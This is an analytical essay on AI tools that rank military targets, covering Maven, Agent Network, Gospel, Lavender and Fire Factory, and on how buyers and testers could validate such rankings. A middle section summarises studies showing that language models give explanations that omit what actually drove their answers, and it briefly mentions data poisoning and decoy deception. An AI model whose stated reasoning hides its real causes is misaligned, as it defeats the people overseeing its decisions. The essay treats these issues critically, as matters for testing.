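The Washington Post cited three people familiar with Maven who said it was helping with "target prioritisation", in a story carried by The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder, summarising the Post's reporting, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can list targets by type, such as radar stations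 or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, but gives no source for this.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes part of this account. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it reports that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and models but does not recommend targets directly. Both accounts could be right if another part of Maven ranks the targets.

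Maven can therefore probably show targets in order of importance, but the reports are compatible with three ways of determining that importance. Staff may have entered a priority for each target, in which case Maven only sorts a column, as a spreadsheet would. A formula may calculate the priority from criteria and weights, or a language model may judge it from documents. Each method would need different tests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software of this kind can "relay priority for engagement" to an army fires officer, which suggests that somebody else has set the priority. However, they are describing a class of software, and they acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about current systems.

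The same July 2026 brief, by two researchers who had studied Maven closely, proposes AI software to speed up the air tasking cycle. It states that this software does not yet exist, although parts may be in development. The main obstacle is data, much of which individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets. Maven's use in a fast air campaign does not show that it was building the prioritised target list.

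The Pentagon has not disclosed the criteria behind any ranking in Maven, their weights, who sets them, or how often officers change the order. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision loop where people had been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and Manson did not say whether prioritising was one of the six points.

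### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

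Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The study doesn't name the interviewees or give any data for the comparison. It also doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time per target or something else. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy hides and communications fail.

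The headcounts of 20 and 2,000 may not cover the same work. At least 21 companies helped to build and maintain the software, and their engineers do not seem to be among the 20. Some of the 2,000 in Iraq may have been gathering data that now reaches the cell automatically. That would be a real saving in staff, but it would come from connecting databases and would not be evidence of how well targets are ranked.

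The wording of this claim has become stronger over time. The 2024 version was that the cell had "demonstrated an ability to match" the Iraq cell. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had done work that "had required" 2,000. This implies that the Iraq cell could not have done the work with fewer people, which the original study did not show.

Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped firing units would one day be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody has reported a test in which a unit reached 1,000 good decisions an hour.

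### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

Another claim is that AI has raised the number of targets from 100 a day to 5,000. CSIS reports that an anonymous official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The 5,000 figure combines the two gains, with computer vision raising 100 to 1,000 and language models raising 1,000 to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), reporting an interview with Manson, describes 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could "process" in a day.

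Processing a target is not the same as striking it, and the official did not publish a test. "Process" might mean that software flagged an object, that an analyst confirmed it or that a target completed the whole staff procedure. The time available for checking each target depends heavily on which meaning applies. If ten people were on duty around the clock and divided 5,000 targets a day between them, with one person examining each, they would have just under three minutes per target. Manson also described an artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each object.

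The campaign against Iran stayed well below 5,000 strikes a day. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper's figure of 5,500 by 11 March averages about 460 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals measure the campaign's pace, not its accuracy, and the first day's targets included a girls' school in Minab.

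These figures do not isolate the effect of AI either. Manson points out that the first day's total need not be due to AI. Staff can build a database of thousands of possible targets before a war starts, and the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and crews. The figures also count different things. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a count of strikes can be much higher than a count of targets.

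If software really can process 5,000 targets a day, prioritisation matters more. A force that can strike 400 of them has to leave out 92 percent, and staff cannot debate each omission as they might with 86 nominations. The targets' ranking on the screen would then determine which ones anyone examined.

### Options within seconds

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Defense Department). The Pentagon is developing the tool with its Pacific, Southern and European commands and with contractors including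 Palantir and Lumbra.

The department says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision. The department does not say whether the tool ranks its options, on what criteria, or how many it shows. If a program finds 200 things worth reporting and shows a commander five, it has in effect ranked them. The commander may choose freely among the five and never learn about a sixth that fitted the intent better. To check for this, a tester would need a record of the options the agents discarded.

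The department promised rigorous testing during development and fielding but gave no results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence official outside the programme said there was enthusiasm for agents across the department and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge. "Within seconds" refers to how fast an option appears, not how long a commander needs to check it.

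### Gospel, Lavender and Fire Factory

Many accounts group the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Fire Factory together, although they do different jobs. Investigations by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call made Gospel and Lavender widely known. Marissa Newman described Fire Factory for Bloomberg in *Israel Quietly Embeds AI Systems in Deadly Military Operations* (2023), drawing on interviews with Israeli officers.

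| System | What it handles | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Buildings and other structures | Proposed targets for an analyst to check |
| Lavender | People | A rating from 1 to 100 of how likely each is to be a militant |
| Fire Factory | Targets that people have already approved | An order of priority, aircraft and munitions for each target, and a schedule |

Fire Factory is the closest of the three to air component prioritisation. It ranks approved targets and assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones. An Israeli colonel told Bloomberg that work that used to take hours took minutes, plus a few more for human review. An Israeli official said that people vetted each target and each raid plan. Bloomberg's article does not give the criteria for priority or any measure of how good the plans are.

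The Israeli military said in November 2023 that its Gospel system rapidly extracts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim that its recommendations fully match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day, about half of which the military attacked. These figures measure how quickly targets were produced, but not whether the important ones came first.

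The account of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024). They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said that the number depended on where officers set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A person below that threshold would not count as a militant, whereas a target below the cut line on a prioritised target list is still a target but has to wait for resources.

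The rating therefore measures confidence in a person's identity, not their importance. A junior member whose phone records fitted the pattern well could score higher than a senior commander who avoided phones. Anyone who used the ratings to set priorities would attack the most easily recognised people first.

According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Responsible Statecraft calls the other 10 percent a "false positive rate", but that figure is the share of flagged people who were innocent. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags. If the 10 percent held for all 37,000 people selected, about 3,700 of them were not members. Gaza had roughly a million adults, so the false positive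 rate in the statistical sense would be about 0.4 percent, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure for the same errors.

The sample also could not show how many real members Lavender missed, because it included only people the system had selected. Nor did it measure the error rate at a lower threshold, which would probably be higher because officers would be adding people about whom the evidence was weaker.

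Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This check could catch a woman the system had flagged, but was unlikely to catch a man it had mistaken for a militant.

The Israeli military rejected this account and said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal requirements. A database that combined sources and gave each person a rating could fit both descriptions of the software. But the two accounts of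 how officers used it cannot both be right for the same cases, and determining which is right would require logs of the reviews, which the military has not published.

### When a language model does the ranking

A weighted formula can rank targets only after somebody has turned each report into scores. A language model can read the component commanders' nominations, the intelligence reports and the commander's guidance as people wrote them. If the river-line headquarters receives a message that the reinforcements may land further south, the model may move the port's targets down the list without waiting for somebody to change a weight. It may also take into account that the corps has a second depot, even if nobody made that a criterion.

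Designers can have the model score each target separately, compare targets in pairs or order the whole list at once. Scoring targets separately is simple, but the model may give many of them the same score. Comparing 86 targets in pairs takes 3,655 questions, and the answers can be circular, with a depot ranked above a bridge, the bridge above a radar and the radar above the depot. Ordering the whole list takes only one question, but a target's position in the input may affect its rank.

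Nadibaidze and colleagues note that older, rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different lists. Designers can remove most of the randomness, but the list may still change when somebody rewords a report or reorders the file.

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues asked 15 language models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. The models favoured one position too regularly for it to be chance. This preference depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers, and was greatest when they were about equally good. On a target list, the same effect would be strongest among targets that are nearly tied, including any at the cut line.

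*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, contradicted itself systematically on 13 percent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04 percent when it reasoned at length first. At those rates, the 3,655 comparisons would include about 475 contradictions with the first model and one or two with the second. The study used factual questions with right answers, whereas two officers can reasonably disagree about whether a depot matters more than a bridge.

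A model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

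A commander who asks why the depot is 34th might therefore get a sensible paragraph about the corps's three days of supplies, when the model had ranked it there because the land component's nomination came late in the file. Staff have to check the explanation by experiment, because they cannot add up weights and scores as they could with a formula. They can move the nomination to the front, reword it without changing the facts, or delete the sentence about supplies, and see whether the depot's rank changes. If deleting the supplies sentence makes no difference, the explanation was probably wrong.

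These studies show which faults to look for, but their percentages are not estimates for a current military system, because all of them used models that are now outdated and none tested target lists. A headquarters would also need to repeat its checks whenever a supplier changed the model, as Palantir has to do with Claude, because the new model might rank the same documents differently under the same instructions.

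If a system that ranks targets from written nominations places vivid ones higher, each component's liaison officers will learn to write vividly, and the order will partly reflect their writing skill. Maven also takes in open-source material such as social media, some of which an adversary may have written to mislead.

Designers can limit these problems by giving the language model a narrower task. It could read the documents and propose a score for each criterion, quoting the passage that supports it. An analyst would check the score, and a formula would apply the commander's weights. Staff could then trace the order to the scores and weights, although a hurried analyst could still miss a bad score. Guidance that fits none of the criteria, such as the message about the southern landing, would not affect the formula, so the model would need to flag it to the staff and leave any change in the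 weights to them.

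## Testing whether the ranking is any good

Testers have no answer key for a prioritised target list, because a target's proper place on it depends on what the commander wants to achieve. Two commanders who agreed on every fact could rank the same supply depot 5th and 50th without either being mistaken. Image recognition is easier to check, because if a program labels an object in a photograph as a truck, somebody can in principle go and look.

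Strike outcomes don't provide a correct ranking to test the program against. Suppose aircraft strike the depot and the northern corps never crosses the river. The staff cannot tell whether the corps would have crossed if those aircraft had gone to a bridge instead, because they only see what followed from the ranking they chose. They also get results mainly for targets ranked high enough to be struck. If the program wrongly puts a vital target at number 70, no aircraft goes there and no damage photographs come back, so the records won't show the mistake and a program that learns from them will keep making it.

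Validating the software, which means showing that it does what its users need in the conditions of use, therefore has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

### Checking the program against its specification

Testers can check whether the program does what its designers specified, which is the only part of the problem with right answers. They can recalculate all 86 totals in a spreadsheet and compare them with the program's. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US manual for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, names more thorough techniques. In differential testing, testers compare the outputs of similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, a second team could write the scoring formula from the same specification and run both versions on the same nominations. In fuzz testing, testers enter random and unexpected values,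 such as a negative weight or a target in two places at once.

Combinatorial testing is used to find faults that appear only when particular settings coincide. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen test cases cover every combination of values for every pair of settings.

Testers can also check how the ranking responds to changed inputs, even if they don't know the correct order. Raising a target's contribution score alone should never lower its rank, and converting distances from miles to kilometres should not change the order. If a language model produces the ranking, testers need to repeat each check many times because its output can vary for the same input. If a fault occurs in one run out of 50, a tester who makes 20 runs has about a two in three chance of missing it.

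These checks cannot find a fault in the specification. If the designers' formula counts the missile launcher's danger to the port twice, a program that implements the formula correctly will still pass.

### Comparing the list with those of experienced officers

The buyer can test the specification by having a panel of officers rank the same targets as the program. The officers need the same guidance and intelligence as the program, and they should finish their lists before seeing the program's, because an officer who has just read one ranking is likely to produce a similar one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, count framing effects among the basic problems of decision-support software.

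A common way to compare two lists is Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. The tester takes every pair of targets and checks whether both lists put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical lists, −1 for exactly reversed lists, and about 0 for unrelated lists. The four-target example produced the orders A, D, C, B and B, D, C, A. Of the six possible pairs of targets, only D and C are in the same order in both lists. The other five are in opposite order, so tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.67.

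Only the commander's priorities differed between the two lists, so a tau this low does not necessarily mean the program failed. Before blaming the program, a tester should check that it was working from the same intent as the panel.

Officers disagree among themselves even when they work from the same commander's intent, and this limits how well any program can score. Suppose three officers rank three targets as A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. The average Kendall's tau between pairs of officers is 0.11. A program that ranks the targets A, B, C scores 1 against the first officer and 0.33 against each of the others, an average of 0.56, which is the highest any order can reach with this panel.

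A supplier could still report a perfect score of 1 by merging the officers' rankings into a single list that the program happens to match, so the buyer should ask for the individual rankings. Once a program disagrees with the officers no more than they disagree with one another, as in the US Navy research on air threats, the same panel can't show whether further changes improve it. A panel also can't expose a mistake that all its members share, which is a real possibility if they trained at the same schools.

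### Errors that an average hides

Kendall's tau gives every pair of targets equal importance, but an air component cares most about which targets fall above the cut line. Three invented programs are each tested against an agreed list of 86 targets, with the line after number 60. Program P reverses the order of the first 60. Program Q swaps numbers 56 to 60 with numbers 61 to 65. Program R moves the first target down to 61st and leaves the others in order. The staff value the first target at 20, those just above the line at 2.1 each and those just below it at 2.0 each, on a scale where zero means no value.

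| Program | Kendall's tau | Correct targets above the line | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.03 | 60 of 60 | 0 |
| Q | 0.99 | 55 of 60 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.97 | 59 of 60 | 18 |

P has by far the worst tau, but it selects exactly the right targets. Q's five mistakes hardly matter, while R's single mistake loses 36 times as much value as all five together. A buyer who saw only the first column would reject P and might well accept R.

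But if bad weather halves the number of missions, a planner who works down P's list will attack the 30 least important of the 60 targets. The cut line is an estimate, so testers should repeat the comparison with the line in several places.

The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's selections that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it selects. On a list with a cut line, Program Q scores 55 out of 60, or 92 percent, on both. These measures reflect how many mistakes the program makes at the line, but not how serious each one is, and "correct" here means only that the panel agreed. The department lets testers add measures suited to the mission, so they could also report the value lost.

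If a hospital or other protected site appears on the list, the checks that should have excluded it have failed. One such entry among 86 would barely change any of these figures, so testers should count these errors separately and investigate each one. Even if 300 independent test lists contain no protected site, the true rate could still be as high as one list in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a headquarters that produces a list every day would get three or four bad ones a year.

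### Simulated campaigns

In a simulation, testers can fight the same campaign with different target lists and compare the outcomes, which they can't do in a real campaign. They need many runs because luck affects each one. Suppose a port stays open in 60 percent of runs with one list and 55 percent with another. Testers would need about 1,500 runs with each list to detect that difference reliably.

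More runs reduce the effect of luck but not of wrong assumptions. For example, striking the depot stops the crossing if the northern corps has three days of supplies in the simulation, but achieves nothing before the reinforcements land if it has ten. A supplier who uses the same assumptions in the ranking program and the simulation will get good results even if the assumptions are wrong. The buyer should have somebody else build the simulation, or at least vary the most important assumptions and check whether the same list still does better.

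The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is an independent office that oversees the testing of military systems in realistic conditions. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E accepts that live tests cannot cover every kind of combat, but insists on rigorous and continuous checks of simulations against physical tests. That year the office rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their simulations. A simulation of a campaign is harder to validate than one of a missile, because testers can compare the missile simulation with live firings but cannot stage a whole campaign.

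### Replaying past operations

In a replay, testers give the program the records of a real operation in the order they arrived, and compare its lists with the ones the staff made. The data are realistic, with the gaps and contradictions of a working headquarters. Testers must withhold anything the staff had not yet learned at that point in the operation. If an analyst corrected the record of a depot's function on day 9, the program should not have the correction when it ranks targets on day 4.

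The same problem is harder to avoid with a language model, which may have been trained on histories of the campaign. It could rank a bridge highly because a historian later called it decisive. The Department of Defense wants operational testers to hold an independent set of data that shares no entries with the developers' data and the developers never see. For a famous campaign, that would rule out much of the public record. Testers could instead use an unpublished exercise or change the campaign's names, dates and geography.

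A replay shows how far the program agrees with the staff of the time, who may have been wrong. The disagreements are the most useful result. If the program ranked a rail junction 8th, the staff ranked it 70th, and the enemy then moved a division through it, reviewers have a case worth studying. They should also look for targets that the program ranked high but that never mattered, or they will count only the program's successes.

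### Running beside a working staff

In shadow use, the program ranks each day's real targets alongside the staff, but nobody acts on its list. If the two lists share 52 of the 60 targets above the line on an average day, then after 30 days there will be 240 places where the staff chose one target and the program another. Reviewers can judge a sample of these without knowing which list each target came from. If they prefer the staff's choice twice as often as the program's, the program is not ready to replace the staff's draft, though it may still catch targets the staff missed.

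This method compares the program with the staff's real performance instead of with perfection. In a study for the Air Force, the US National Academies expect users to judge any AI tool against how well they did before they had it. Somebody must therefore measure the staff's performance before they start using the program, which headquarters rarely have time to do.

Shadow use also tests whether the program can get the data it needs. A program that performs well on a clean test file may lack data in a real headquarters, where much of the information sits in units' own slides and spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, in their study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommend putting such tools into command centres during real operations so that users can gain experience and report problems to the engineers. Shadow use would provide much of that feedback before anyone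 relied on the list. It cannot show how officers behave once they see the list, so testing that requires trials with human crews.

### Monitoring after fielding

Adversaries change their methods, suppliers update their models, and units change how they report. The Department of Defense requires testers to support monitoring of fielded systems, including timely detection of data drift, when incoming data stop resembling the test data. It also wants ways to disengage a system or return to an earlier version if problems appear.

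The staff could track how many entries have missing fields, how old the average record is, and how often officers move a target across the cut line. If officers used to move ten targets a day and now move one, the list may have improved or they may have stopped checking it. To find out, the staff could have an officer rank 20 of the day's targets without seeing the program's order, and compare the two rankings every week.

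### When a program is confidently wrong

A ranking has no right answer, but many of its inputs do, such as whether an object is a missile launcher. If a program attaches a confidence to each identification, testers can check its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it identified with about 90 percent confidence, a well-calibrated program should have got about 90 percent right, and the same should hold at 60 percent and 30 percent.

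In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson made public a bad failure of this kind in an experimental target-recognition program the service had tried. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised the program as performing well in perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change. According to the Defense One report quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson estimated that it was right about 25 percent of the time in the new conditions.

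Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Simpson said the program was 90 percent confident that it was right, and blamed the training data. The 90 percent was the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. Low accuracy alone would have been a smaller problem, because a reported confidence of 25 percent would have alerted users. Suppose a headquarters accepts identifications with at least 85 percent confidence. If the program identifies 100 objects at 90 percent confidence but is right only 25 percent of the time, all 100 go forward and 75 of them are wrong.

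Testers can measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct identification counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A program that always reports 90 percent confidence and is right 25 percent of the time scores 0.61, while one that always reports 50 percent scores 0.25 however often it is right. Good calibration isn't enough, since a program that is right 25 percent of the time and reports 25 percent for every object is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the staff tell right identifications from wrong ones.

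The 25 percent figure dates from 2021 and is too old to be a guide to current models. It was one rough estimate from a test that changed both the viewing angle and the number of missiles, so it does not show which change hurt performance. Comparable public figures for 2025 and 2026 systems are scarce. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports hallucinations, meaning outputs that are nonsensical or don't match the source material, in later Air Force tests. A buyer would need to know how many hallucinations there were, out of how many tasks, and whether the program marked any of them as uncertain.

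### Trying to break the ranking

Stress tests show under which conditions a ranking holds, and the simplest one varies the weights. A commander who ranks contribution first, threat second and urgency third rules out five-sixths of the possible sets of weights, but many remain. If a tester draws weights uniformly at random from those that fit this order, target A from the four-target example comes first in 55 percent of draws, C in 25 percent, D in 14 percent and B in 6 percent. However, D is in the top two in 75 percent of draws, compared with 67 percent for A.

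On a long list, the same method gives the share of draws in which each target ranks above the cut line. A target that ranks above it in nearly every draw is a safe choice for anyone who accepts the commander's order of importance and the scores. The staff can spend their time on the targets that are above the line in some draws and below it in others.

An air tasking order takes about three days to prepare, so to test the effect of stale records, testers can give the program the day 4 records, then the day 7 records, and count how many of the 60 targets stay above the line. If only 40 do, a third of the plan depends on information that will be out of date when the aircraft take off. Testers should also age individual records artificially and check that the screen distinguishes a launcher last seen 36 hours ago from one seen ten minutes ago.

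A missing score can move a target from one end of the list to the other, depending on what the program substitutes for it. If target A's contribution score is missing, substituting zero gives A a total of 0.11, and substituting the average of the other three targets' contribution scores gives it 0.45. Both put A last. Substituting the maximum gives A 0.72 and puts it first. Users should know which value the program substitutes and be able to see which scores are guesses.

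Testing the ranking against deception requires a team that plays the adversary. An enemy who learned what the program ranks highly could build decoys to match, and ten convincing decoys near the top of the list would push ten real targets below the cutoff for assigning missions. The Department of Defense includes several attacks on software in its survivability tests, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to train or test a model, and evasion, which misleads a model in use. For a ranking tool, the useful results are the number of missions each deception wasted and the time the staff took to notice it.

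To test how the program would perform in a new theatre, the testers should hold back all the data from one theatre. If they hold back a random tenth of the records instead, the developers may train the program on Monday's photograph of a depot and the testers may test it on Tuesday's. The program will do well because the depot was in its training data. The department's manual requires the independent data to include cases unlike those in training, to show how the system performs when conditions change.

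### What the test rules require

The US manual took effect in December 2024. It covers any data system, software or tool that uses AI, not only weapons. Besides independent data, test strategies must include documents that describe the data and each model's limits, a plan for evaluating people and software together, and a plan for monitoring changes that might call for new tests. The Department of Defense also wants testers to help shape contracts so they can obtain the training data, the models and enough detail to check the developer's results.

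How far these rules apply to a ranking tool depends on how the tool works. They concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly exclude generative AI until suitable test procedures mature. If Maven Smart System only sorts priorities that staff have entered, that function hardly counts as AI. A weighted formula might count, because the manual's definition includes systems that make recommendations for human-defined objectives. Ranking by a language model that judges documents is the hardest kind to check, and the rules exclude it for now.

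The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. In the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for the guidebook still describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as emerging.

The testing rules are also likely to change. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called for test policies that require repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it and its partners would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals.

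NATO declared its version of Maven fully operational on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations and earned full security accreditation for classified networks. Accreditation concerns the protection of information, and meeting the requirements is evidence that the system ranks targets well only if those requirements included a standard for ranking.

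### What test offices have published

Maven is not among the 173 systems on DOT&E's public oversight list for September 2025, and the office's annual report has no chapter on it. A system can qualify for the list because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or its role in making a critical combat mission possible. Maven seems to qualify on at least the last two grounds, and the order to make it a programme of record has strengthened the case for including it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that some sources questioned the effort's early impacts, but such remarks are not a substitute for a test report.

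A ranking tool for an air component would probably have to work with the air operations centre's existing software, so faults in one could affect the other. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for the 2023 fiscal year reported that the Air Force was still deploying a set of upgrades to that software, called Block 20, but had delayed operational testing until better versions came out. Block 20 includes the program meant to connect the centre's applications. A year later, DOT&E wrote that neither Block 20 nor the whole system had an approved test strategy. DOT&E issued an early report on Block 20 in May 2025 and one on its cyber vulnerabilities that July.

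Independent tests do find faults. Of the 11 systems of all kinds whose operational effectiveness DOT&E could assess in the 2025 fiscal year, it found four effective, three ineffective and four partly effective. But DOT&E's authorised civilian posts have been cut from 126 to 30, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), citing GAO. DOT&E oversees 173 systems, or nearly six for each civilian post, compared with 1.4 before the cut, although it also has military staff. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of undocumented faults reaching the forces.

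The public may also see less of what the office finds. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked the defence secretary to justify classifying test reports that used to be unclassified. Maven may therefore have been tested, but without a public report, outsiders cannot examine any results.

### What a buyer should ask to see

A supplier will often have better evidence for a tool's other functions than for its ranking. High accuracy at finding vehicles in photographs, or a faster targeting cycle, does not show that the tool ranks targets well. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same caution applies to praise.

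The buyer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, and then ask for:

- one complete list with the guidance, scores, weights and exclusions behind it, so that the staff can recalculate it themselves
- each panel member's ranking, and how far the members agreed with one another
- results with the cut line in several places, and an account of the worst individual errors
- calibration figures for each sensor and theatre, with the number of cases behind them
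- a test on a theatre that the developers never saw, run by somebody they do not pay
- the tests that the program failed, and what the developers changed afterwards
- a contractual right to the data and models, and to repeat the tests after every update

The supplier's list of failures may be the most informative item, because a supplier who has tested a program hard will have found some. If a tool uses a language model to rank targets, the staff cannot recalculate the ranking, so the buyer should instead ask for repeated runs on reworded and reordered documents.

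Few suppliers will have all of this for a new product. A buyer who still wants the tool can begin with shadow use and let the staff rely on it first for small tasks they can check themselves, such as finding duplicate nominations.

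## Testing the staff and the software together

Shadow use compares the software's list with the staff's. Once a headquarters adopts the tool, the only list that counts is the one officers approve after seeing the software's proposal. A tool that ranks well alone can still make that list worse, because officers may accept its mistakes and reject its better suggestions.

In this invented example, the staff and the software each choose the more important target in every one of 100 pairs. A panel has already agreed on the right answers.

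| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 70 | 15 |
| Software wrong | 10 | 5 |

Alone, the staff get 80 pairs right and the software gets 85. If the staff always follow the software, they also get 85, and if they choose the right answer in every disagreement, they get 95. But if they accept the software's answer on the ten pairs where they were right, and keep their own on 12 of the 15 where the software was right, they get 73, which is fewer than either gets alone.

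Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments, few of them military. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as they do when ranking targets. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

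Testers need to record each officer's choice before and after the software's recommendation appears. They can then count the bad recommendations that officers reject and the good judgements that officers abandon for bad recommendations. They also need to measure the officers' workload, usually with a questionnaire or a second task, and the time to a final decision, because a tool that saves 10 minutes of ranking but adds 15 minutes of checking slows the staff down.

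### The first DASH round

The US Air Force has tried decision software with working crews in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, developers write tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, and the crews try the tools in a simulated battle. Each round covers one or more decisions from the Transformational Model. Deb Henley of an Air Force public affairs office wrote most of the official accounts, so they give the organisers' view.

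The April 2025 round tested "perceive actionable entity", the task of deciding which actions toward an object were possible, permissible and desirable, from striking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and one Air Force team wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the crews first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews did alone, with errors "on par with human error".

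If software has the same error rate as a crew but gives three times as many answers, it makes three times as many mistakes, and someone has to find them all. For example, if one answer in five is wrong, a crew that gives 15 answers makes three mistakes, while software that gives 45 makes nine.

The order of the scenarios also favoured the software. The crews had already practised on one scenario when they got the software, and the second scenario may have been easier. Testers can deal with both problems by giving half the crews the software first and swapping the scenarios between the groups.

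Reports of the round also differed on whose performance had improved. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team behind the trials, told Henley that the software had responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported instead that people could address twice as many problems. Software can answer twice as many problems without the crew making more good decisions, so a buyer needs to know whether the Air Force measured the software's answers or the crew's decisions.

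### Plans that looked sound

The July 2025 round tested "match effectors", the choice of weapon system. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without help and then built tools for them. The crews tested the tools in 45-minute simulations, and the final demonstrations compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

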